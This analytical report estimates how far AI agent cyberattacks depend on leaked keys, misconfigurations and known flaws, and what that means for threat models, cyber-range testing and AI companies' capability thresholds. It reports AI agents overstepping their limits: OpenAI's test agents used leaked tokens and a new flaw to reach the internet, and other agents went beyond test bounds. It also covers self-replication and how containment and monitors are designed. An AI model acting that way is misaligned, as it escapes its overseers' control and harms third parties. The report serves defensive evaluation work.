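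Counting only the first step of a breach misses most credential abuse. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of Verizon's breaches, three times the share in which credential abuse was the first step. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack. The agent cases follow the same pattern, in that agents got in by various means and then used secrets.

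### Is agents' dependence unusual?

These figures don't show that agents depend on exposure more than human attackers do. Half of the classified agent cases began with exposure alone. For human attackers, the comparable share is around a tenth in Verizon's and Mandiant's annual figures, counting only credentials, and 53% among Google Cloud's customers. The agents' share falls within this range mainly because the range is so wide.

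It wasn't rare for human attackers to exploit unknown flaws either. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days. One was in SAP's business software. At least four groups probably used it before SAP issued a patch, and six more began using it afterwards. Groups that start using a flaw later need much less skill than the first ones, and discoveries spread among OpenAI's agents in the same way.

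These statistics are mostly a baseline for attackers without agents. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data end before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Attackers who used AI in that period mostly used it for familiar methods. For the typical malicious tool built with AI help, Verizon found 55 existing examples that did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of its observations involved an uncommon technique.

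Agents seem to be used for the same kinds of attack their operators already carried out. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists established groups, including the Chinese state-linked Salt Typhoon, that use ARTEX to speed up their existing attacks on credentials and web applications. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* applies the "logging in" slogan to ARTEX too, although about half of the entry routes the FBI lists are software flaws.

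The one visible difference is that about a fifth of the intrusions in Verizon's data began with deceiving people, while none of the ten agent cases clearly did. Agents may be worse at deception, their operators may not have asked for it, or test designers may have left out employees to deceive. The difference matters for D because revoking keys and patching software do little against a convincing phone call. A human group that relies on such calls would have a low D even if it had no technical skill.

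### What an attacker does when a way in disappears

D depends heavily on substitution, meaning that an attacker who loses one way in finds another. Let *e* be the share of successful intrusions in which exposure or a known flaw played a part at any stage, and *r* the share of those that the attacker would have completed some other way. Then, if the remaining intrusions go on as before,

D = e(1 − r)

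Researchers can measure *e* from incident logs, but not *r*. The strong invented agent, for example, got into 80 companies and would still get into 30 after hardening. If it used exposure or a known flaw in all 80 cases because that was easiest, *e* is 100% and *r* is 37.5%. If it did so in only 60 cases, *e* is 75% and *r* is about 17%. D is 62.5% in both cases. Reporting *e* alone therefore overstates the dependence of an agent that has alternatives. Counting only entries may understate dependence.

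Google Cloud thinks it has seen attackers switch methods on a large scale. Among its customers, software flaws rose from 2.9% of initial entries in the first half of 2025 to 44.5% in the second, while weak or absent credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. The company suggests that its own stronger default settings had blocked the easier methods, so attackers turned to harder ones.

Attackers may have added a new way in when React2Shell and similar flaws appeared, without giving up the old ones. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a rush of attacks through new flaws would lower every other share even if nobody had changed tactics. Among the intrusions that didn't involve a software flaw, weak or absent credentials made up about 49% in both halves of the year. Google Cloud doesn't state how many intrusions it counted, but its percentages fit totals of 34 for the first half and 81 for the second,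 though multiples of those totals would also fit. If the totals are 34 and 81, intrusions through weak or absent credentials rose from 16 to 22, those through misconfigurations from 10 to 17, and those through software flaws from 1 to 36.

OpenAI's agents provide clearer evidence. On July 5 and 6, after agents had taken over the package server, OpenAI took it offline, revoked their credentials, removed the shared login from new tasks and blocked the vulnerable functions. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product to reach the internet. For these agents and this target, *r* was evidently high. However, they had advantages that an outside attacker would lack. The research model had trained during a period when agents were already misusing the package server, and the product turned out to have many flaws.

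The person behind the FortiGate campaign was at the other extreme and usually moved on when a way in was closed. For any one well-protected company, *r* was close to zero.

Attackers can also substitute one victim for another, and agents make this easier. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarizes an account by the security company CrowdStrike of one operator whose agents attacked more than 200 organizations in 11 days. The agents changed course when something blocked them and avoided machines with security software. This flexibility required a lot of computation. In one intrusion, the agents used roughly 1.4 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) on planning alone.

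Because an agent can switch between victims, partial hardening may do little to reduce the total number of victims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 companies are easy to enter and an agent has time to rob 100 of them. If half of the 500 fix their systems, the agent can still rob 100 of the other 250. It has to scan about twice as many companies to find each victim, but scanning takes little time. Each company that hardens its systems protects itself, but the total starts to fall only when more than 80% of the easy targets have done so, leaving fewer than 100. D doesn't show this threshold because it compares only the totals with no hardening and with full hardening.

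### Intrusions that nobody counts

Every figure so far comes from intrusions that somebody noticed, investigated and made public. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), organizations discovered 52% of intrusions internally, learned of 34% from an outside party and learned of 14% from the attackers. Spies who log in with valid passwords have every reason to stay hidden, unlike ransomware gangs, which have to announce themselves to be paid.

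Mandiant's percentages also cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attacker entered, and some methods are harder to identify than others. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, while many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of the entry is often gone by the time anyone looks. Such intruders are often skilled, so the identified cases probably underrepresent previously unknown flaws. They may also underrepresent stolen keys, because a valid login leaves little that looks suspicious.

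Another problem is recognizing that an attacker was an agent. Noisy or careless operators are the easiest to identify, and they presumably depend more on easy targets, so the missing criminal cases probably involve more skill than the published ones. The AI companies' cases are biased differently, because those models ran without the usual safeguards. The overall direction of these biases is hard to determine.

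The ten cases also date from before or during a rapid rise in attacks by agents, so they may not resemble later ones. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks over about three weeks in November. In October, their employer, the cloud security company Wiz, had already linked nine disclosed incidents to the trend. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but the growth it reports is consistent with the British and American government warnings.

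### Estimates for broad and targeted attacks

S(hardened) can almost never be observed outside a test, because few organizations are hardened. In Verizon's data, organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as actively exploited. Suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud. The ranges below for D, which assume that every target is fully hardened, are therefore judgements rather than measurements.

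| Type of attack | Agents using cheap models | Strongest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, against any weak target | High: 75–100% | Moderate to high: 50–90% |
| Against one chosen company | High, but from a low success rate | Moderate: 30–80% |

The order of these estimates is more reliable than the numbers themselves. Broad attacks should depend more on exposure and known flaws than targeted attacks do, because the attacker can pick careless victims. Weaker agents should also depend on them more than stronger agents do, as the ExploitGym results suggest.

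The British cyber agency's view that good practice could have stopped "nearly everything" supports an estimate at the top of the range for broad attacks with cheap models. The flaws that ARTEX finds in companies' own applications support a lower estimate, since patching published flaws doesn't remove them. The range is wider for the strongest agents because a single unknown flaw in popular software could let them into thousands of hardened companies at once. Human groups did something close to this in 2025 with the flaws in business software that Mandiant describes.

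Removing leaked secrets and bad settings without patching would reduce broad attacks by much less, plausibly 20% to 70% over a year. The lower figure would apply when attackers can exploit a flaw like React2Shell on thousands of unpatched servers, and the higher one when they have no such flaw.

The estimate for a strong agent and one chosen company is based largely on the Hugging Face intrusion. Revoking the leaked tokens would probably have delayed those agents but not kept them out, so D for entry alone would be near the bottom of the range or below it. Narrower permissions would probably have protected the other clusters, the source code and the internal network, so D for those goals is near the top. They would have only partly protected the benchmark data, so D for that goal falls in between.

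## Consequences for threat models and capability evaluations

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, advises developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models, including which vulnerabilities the attacker can use. For AI agents, the assumption about vulnerabilities can matter as much as the choice of AI model, since the same agent may break into most companies in one group and almost none in another.

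### Any victim or one particular target

An attacker who wants money, passwords or computing power can skip well-defended companies and still find plenty of victims, but one who wants to shut down a particular power station has to get past whatever defenses it has.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A single break-in could do that much harm in only a few places. OpenAI mentions military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure. A model that got around the monitoring of that infrastructure could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Stealing a leading model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computers run the model) also requires getting into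 one of a few companies.

Broad attacks would need many victims to reach that level. If each victim lost a hypothetical $1 million, $200 billion in damage would require 200,000 victims. By comparison, CloudSEK linked the React2Keys servers to at least 400 organizations. Losses would mount faster if the victims depended on one another or if the attack spread by itself. One of the Forum's examples of a catastrophic cyberattack is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. It moved between machines using known flaws and passwords it collected along the way, so an attack doesn't have to defeat hardened systems to be catastrophic.

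Critical systems aren't always hardened, either. Demir and colleagues found a top-level cloud key on the website of a bank that the global financial system depends on. Many scenarios also fall between the two kinds of attacker, because an attacker may need a power company but not a particular one. Suppose that 5% of power companies have a powerful key exposed at any time, independently of one another. An attacker who needs one particular company has a 5% chance of finding one. If any of 40 companies would do, the chance that at least one has exposed a key is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

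### Weaker models and changing surroundings

Leaked secrets and misconfigured systems make weaker models more dangerous because they remove the hardest steps of an attack. An agent that can't find a new flaw in a firewall can still log in with a factory password. Safeguards on the strongest models don't prevent this because criminals can use other models, and some already run ARTEX on cheap Chinese ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a particular concern because their developers can't add filters later or cut off criminal users.

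The risk from a model can also rise or fall while the model stays the same. An agent that could not have discovered React2Shell could exploit it once the flaw was public and others had shown how. Conversely, if a cloud provider starts revoking leaked keys automatically, every agent immediately loses some attack capability.

Companies mostly reassess a model when the model itself changes. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new model before its first release, and later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google also monitors incidents after release and may update its assessments, which could account for changes in the model's surroundings. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models, including old ones, every three to six months,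 a fixed schedule that better suits risks that can change while the model stays the same.

Testers could update a cyber range with recently published flaws and typical leaks, then rerun an old model on it at fairly low cost. Nobody can recall an open-weight model if the result is bad, but system owners would learn which faults had become urgent to fix.

### Stolen AI keys as computing power

A leaked database password matters because of what is in the database, whereas a leaked key to an AI service gives an attacker computing power to use against anyone.

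In March 2026 a thief took such a key from METR, the organization that agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, behind a Google login. The app, largely written by AI, had a fault that silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The thief got one of the agents to reveal the key and added a way to get back into the server. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of public AI model credits that the models' developer had given METR for free.

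METR did not notice the extra use at first because it often runs very large tests, so heavy use and odd error messages were normal. Not everyone could see on its dashboard when the service was rejecting requests for exceeding the limits. METR also received no bill, and there was no way to set a spending limit on the key. Once METR realized that the extra use didn't come from a test, it found the server, replaced the credentials on it and alerted the developer.

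Truffle Security estimated how much thieves could take in a year from all the live OpenAI and Anthropic keys in Hugging Face datasets. This one key supplied about two thirds of that amount in three weeks, so a few keys with high limits could make the estimate far too low.

Other thefts have been faster. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* relays a finding by the security research group Unit 42 that criminals feed stolen AI keys into gray-market resale services within minutes. In one case the owner's charges reached nearly $1 million. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who usually paid $180 a month, until someone ran up the $82,000 bill in two days with their key.

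The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, the agent system that attacked the university network, cost about $18 an hour. At that price, $600,000 would pay for about 33,000 hours, enough to run 66 agents around the clock for three weeks. Newer models may cost more, and their public versions have filters that block some attacks. METR's stolen key gave access only to public models, so those filters presumably applied.

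Some keys would give an attacker better models as well as more computing power. METR, for example, holds keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards. In May 2026 it learned that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. They used agents heavily to look for security flaws, tried stolen passwords and tried to deceive staff. METR believes they got no sensitive data.

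During that campaign, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. A bug in this query interface could have revealed unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models. The attackers probed the interface in passing but apparently missed the bug, which an independent researcher later found and reported. Even attackers who use agents can overlook a valuable exposed service.

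### Could an agent keep itself running?

The METR theft is relevant to an older concern that an agent might escape its developer's control and get the computing power to keep running. OpenAI calls this autonomous replication and adaptation. Its definition covers surviving, making copies, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources, and committing illegal activities that together cause severe harm. OpenAI treats it as a research topic and has not set a formal threshold because it considers the threat model too immature.

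Anthropic has also given replication less weight over time. Its first policy, in 2023, made the ability to replicate a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing instead, having concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require those safeguards. None of the four thresholds in its current policy is specifically about replication.

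The theft shows that someone with a stolen key can use a great deal of AI computing for weeks without the key's owner noticing, even when the owner specializes in AI. It doesn't show that an agent can sustain itself, since METR attributes the theft to outside attackers and doesn't suggest an agent stole the key for its own use. The circumstances were also unusually favorable to the attackers, because a paying customer would probably have reached a spending limit or noticed the bill.

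An agent could keep itself running on stolen computing in two ways. It could use someone else's access key to run on its developer's service, but the developer could then cut it off. It could also run an open-weight model or stolen weights on servers it had broken into, but it would need powerful machines and would have to replace any that their owners shut down.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic included parts of this. OpenAI's agents set up a base on a stranger's application and stored files in another person's account. But the models ran on computing that OpenAI provided, so the company could have stopped them by ending the test. Claude Mythos 5 struggled even to open an email account. Agents have stolen credentials and worked for days, but none in these incidents hosted or paid for its own model.

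### What a closed range leaves out

A closed cyber range can understate what an agent can break into because it lacks the leaked credentials and exposed systems found on the internet. OpenAI's agents relied on 14 leaked tokens, a leaked account and an open application, all outside the test environment. A range also contains only the targets its designers built. Claude Opus 4.7 failed against its exercise target but quickly got into a real company, so a test that recorded only the exercise result would have suggested that the model couldn't break in.

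Ranges can also overstate how far an agent would get in a real network, because designers make sure there is a route to the goal, and a real network may have fewer weaknesses. The Forum points out that ranges often lack defenders. On a real network, someone may be watching and disconnect the intruder. The Forum also notes that capture-the-flag exercises give the agent an explicit objective, while a real attacker works under ambiguity.

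A closed range probably understates what an agent could do if it is willing to attack any victim, because the agent can't search widely for weak targets there, but it probably overstates the chance of success for an agent that must break into one particular well-defended company.

### Testing with and without exposure

Testers can correct for much of this by reporting which working secrets the cyber range contained and where the agent could find them, which settings were insecure, which patches were missing, and whether anyone was monitoring and could respond. Readers could then judge whether a 60% completion rate came from a network like their own.

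A better remedy is to run the same agent on two versions of a range, one with typical exposure and one hardened, with the same time and money for each. Comparing the two success rates directly measures the agent's dependence, D. Wang and colleagues did something similar by switching memory protections on and off, but no developer has published such a comparison for leaked secrets.

Paired tests need more attempts than most range tests have used. If an agent succeeded 60% of the time on the exposed version and 30% on the hardened one, D would be 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 42 attempts on each version. Spreading the attempts over many networks would be better than repeating one, because a single powerful key can decide the result.

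Testing an agent on a system only before and after all repairs doesn't show which repairs mattered. Leaked secrets, misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Testing all eight would show, for instance, whether revoking the secrets helps much while the known vulnerabilities remain. It may not, because the agent can switch to another way in.

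To make up for the missing internet, testers could copy some public code and web pages into the range, replacing the real secrets with fake ones that open only machines in the range. The measurement studies suggest realistic proportions of keys that work and keys that open something valuable. Fewer than one in a thousand key-like strings found on websites worked, and about 8% of the working AWS keys in Truffle Security's retest gave full control of a company's account. A range where every key works and opens something valuable would make the agent's job far too easy.

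A well-hardened version of a test network might have no solution. Agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it and may go beyond the test's limits, so Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable. Testers would need especially strong isolation when running hardened versions, and could tell the agent that it is acceptable to report finding no way in.

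### Hardened targets in the companies' thresholds

AI companies set thresholds that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. They differ in whether the threshold depends on how well defended the targets are:

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Defenses of the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations or the use of practically relevant flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations |
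| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help, or carry out new attack strategies from a general goal | "Hardened" |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, as of January 2026 | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not mentioned |
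| Meta, Cyber 1, as of January 2026 | Automate the complete takeover of a company-sized network | Best practice, such as full patching and a second login step |

OpenAI's two levels roughly match the two kinds of attacker. The company associates High with a much larger volume of existing attacks, and Critical with catastrophes such as attacks on military or industrial systems. A larger volume of existing attacks would mostly hit systems that nobody has hardened. In the earlier invented example, the weak agent got into 20 of 100 companies before their systems were hardened and none afterward. That agent could cause the harm OpenAI associates with High and still fail every test against a hardened target. The definition of High allows for this, since it gives attacks on hardened targets as only one example of removing obstacles, but testers who concentrate on that example could miss such an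 agent.

OpenAI doesn't specify in these thresholds what makes a target hardened, though the definition affects whether a model is rated Critical. If a model reaches that level, the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model because it could exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so it might have decided otherwise under its own standard.

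Astra's designation is based on its skill at finding flaws, so it would stay the same even if every leaked key stopped working. The designation is a useful warning about particular, well-defended targets, but it is little help in estimating how many ordinary companies a cheaper model could enter. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the policy to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in.

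Google bases its criterion on harm, which avoids having to define "hardened". A model that could cause severe harm using only leaked passwords would meet the criterion if its help raised expected harm above what people could cause without generative AI. However, expected harm is hard to measure in a test, and it depends on surroundings that can change even when the model doesn't.

The Anthropic wording in the table comes from the Forum's list. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyber offense in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a California law and which sorts models into tiers. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also proposed that governments require developers to test for cyber offense.

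Meta's wording comes closest to describing an actual network. But a fully patched network that requires a second login step can still contain working keys in readable files, and programs that use those keys usually don't have to pass the second step. A standard for test networks should therefore also cover secrets and permissions. The Forum acknowledges that companies have limited consensus on security best practices and suggests that they may need to agree on them.

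The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count help to one attacker who could do great damage or the combined effect of helping many novices, where exposure matters more. One solution would be to set separate thresholds for how many ordinary systems an agent can compromise as it finds them and for how well it does against hardened systems, with a published description of both.

### Why not test on the live internet?

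The live internet has the real leaks and defenders that ranges lack, but the owners of its systems haven't agreed to take part in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 with internet access affected real people and organizations. Testers also remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which makes such accidents more likely.

The results would be hard to interpret as well. Owners revoke keys and other attackers change systems between runs, so testers couldn't repeat the test under the same conditions. They also couldn't harden the systems for comparison, since they have no right to repair strangers' systems.

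Anthropic now recommends that cyber tests have no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should keep the key for that connection outside the test environment, where an agent can't take it. They should state the limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access, a claim that proved false in the July incidents. A monitor should stop any run that goes beyond those limits. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, if it can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

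In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also set out a policy to contain models in isolated environments during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. That may still be too slow to prevent a first intrusion, but it would have prevented most of what happened at Hugging Face over several days.

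Trials run with the network owner's consent are a better source of real weaknesses. The university that hosted ARTEMIS fixed every weakness the participants found. Running the same agent again after such repairs would provide a real paired test, though only for one network.

### Would better housekeeping solve the problem?

If most attacks depend on leaked keys, bad settings and missing patches, system owners could perhaps deal with the danger by fixing these problems, without anyone having to restrict AI models. The British cyber agency found that established practice could have stopped nearly everything it saw, which supports this view. These fixes also protect against human attackers, so they would be worthwhile even if agents are less dangerous than they seem.

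Getting enough owners to do it is difficult. Most leaked secrets on GitHub keep working for years, even after warnings. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, lists weak access controls and insecure software among problems that "have persisted for decades". METR had strong login requirements, narrow permissions and monitoring, but still lost a key because one researcher had put it on a personal server outside those controls. An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also target the owners who have done nothing.

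Securing leaked secrets and fixing misconfigurations can't remove unknown flaws, which matter most for targets where a single break-in could be catastrophic. OpenAI says defenders have a limited time, a "defender's window", to use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have wide access to the same abilities. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such AI, but the rapid spread of ARTEX makes its concern about time reasonable.

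The companies that issue keys can revoke leaked ones automatically, and AI providers can put a spending limit on every key, including those for free credits. These measures are more promising than housekeeping that depends on millions of owners. A $10,000 spending limit would have reduced METR's loss by 98%.

### Do leaked keys count as capability?

The opposite objection is that breaking in with a leaked key shows nothing about an agent's abilities, because a simple script could have used the same key. Counting such break-ins would then exaggerate what AI can do. This criticism is fair when a test's designers leave an administrator's password in the first file the agent opens. Success against careless companies is also poor evidence of how an agent would perform against hardened ones.

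Victims suffer the same loss however the attacker got in. OpenAI's policy partly accounts for this. One of its conditions for tracking a danger is that existing tools could not have produced the same outcome, and it counts a difference in scale, cost or type of attacker as a new outcome. If an agent lets one novice attack thousands of companies, which used to take a skilled team, it has increased the risk even if every password was already public.

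Using leaked keys well also takes some ability, since few of them work and fewer give access to anything valuable. Testers can measure how much this ability adds by giving a simple script the same range and the same secrets. If the script reaches 15 of 100 machines and the agent reaches 40, the other 25 are due to the agent, although it might have reached few of them without the keys. The Forum already recommends comparing models with other available tools, and a script would take little work to add to a paired test.
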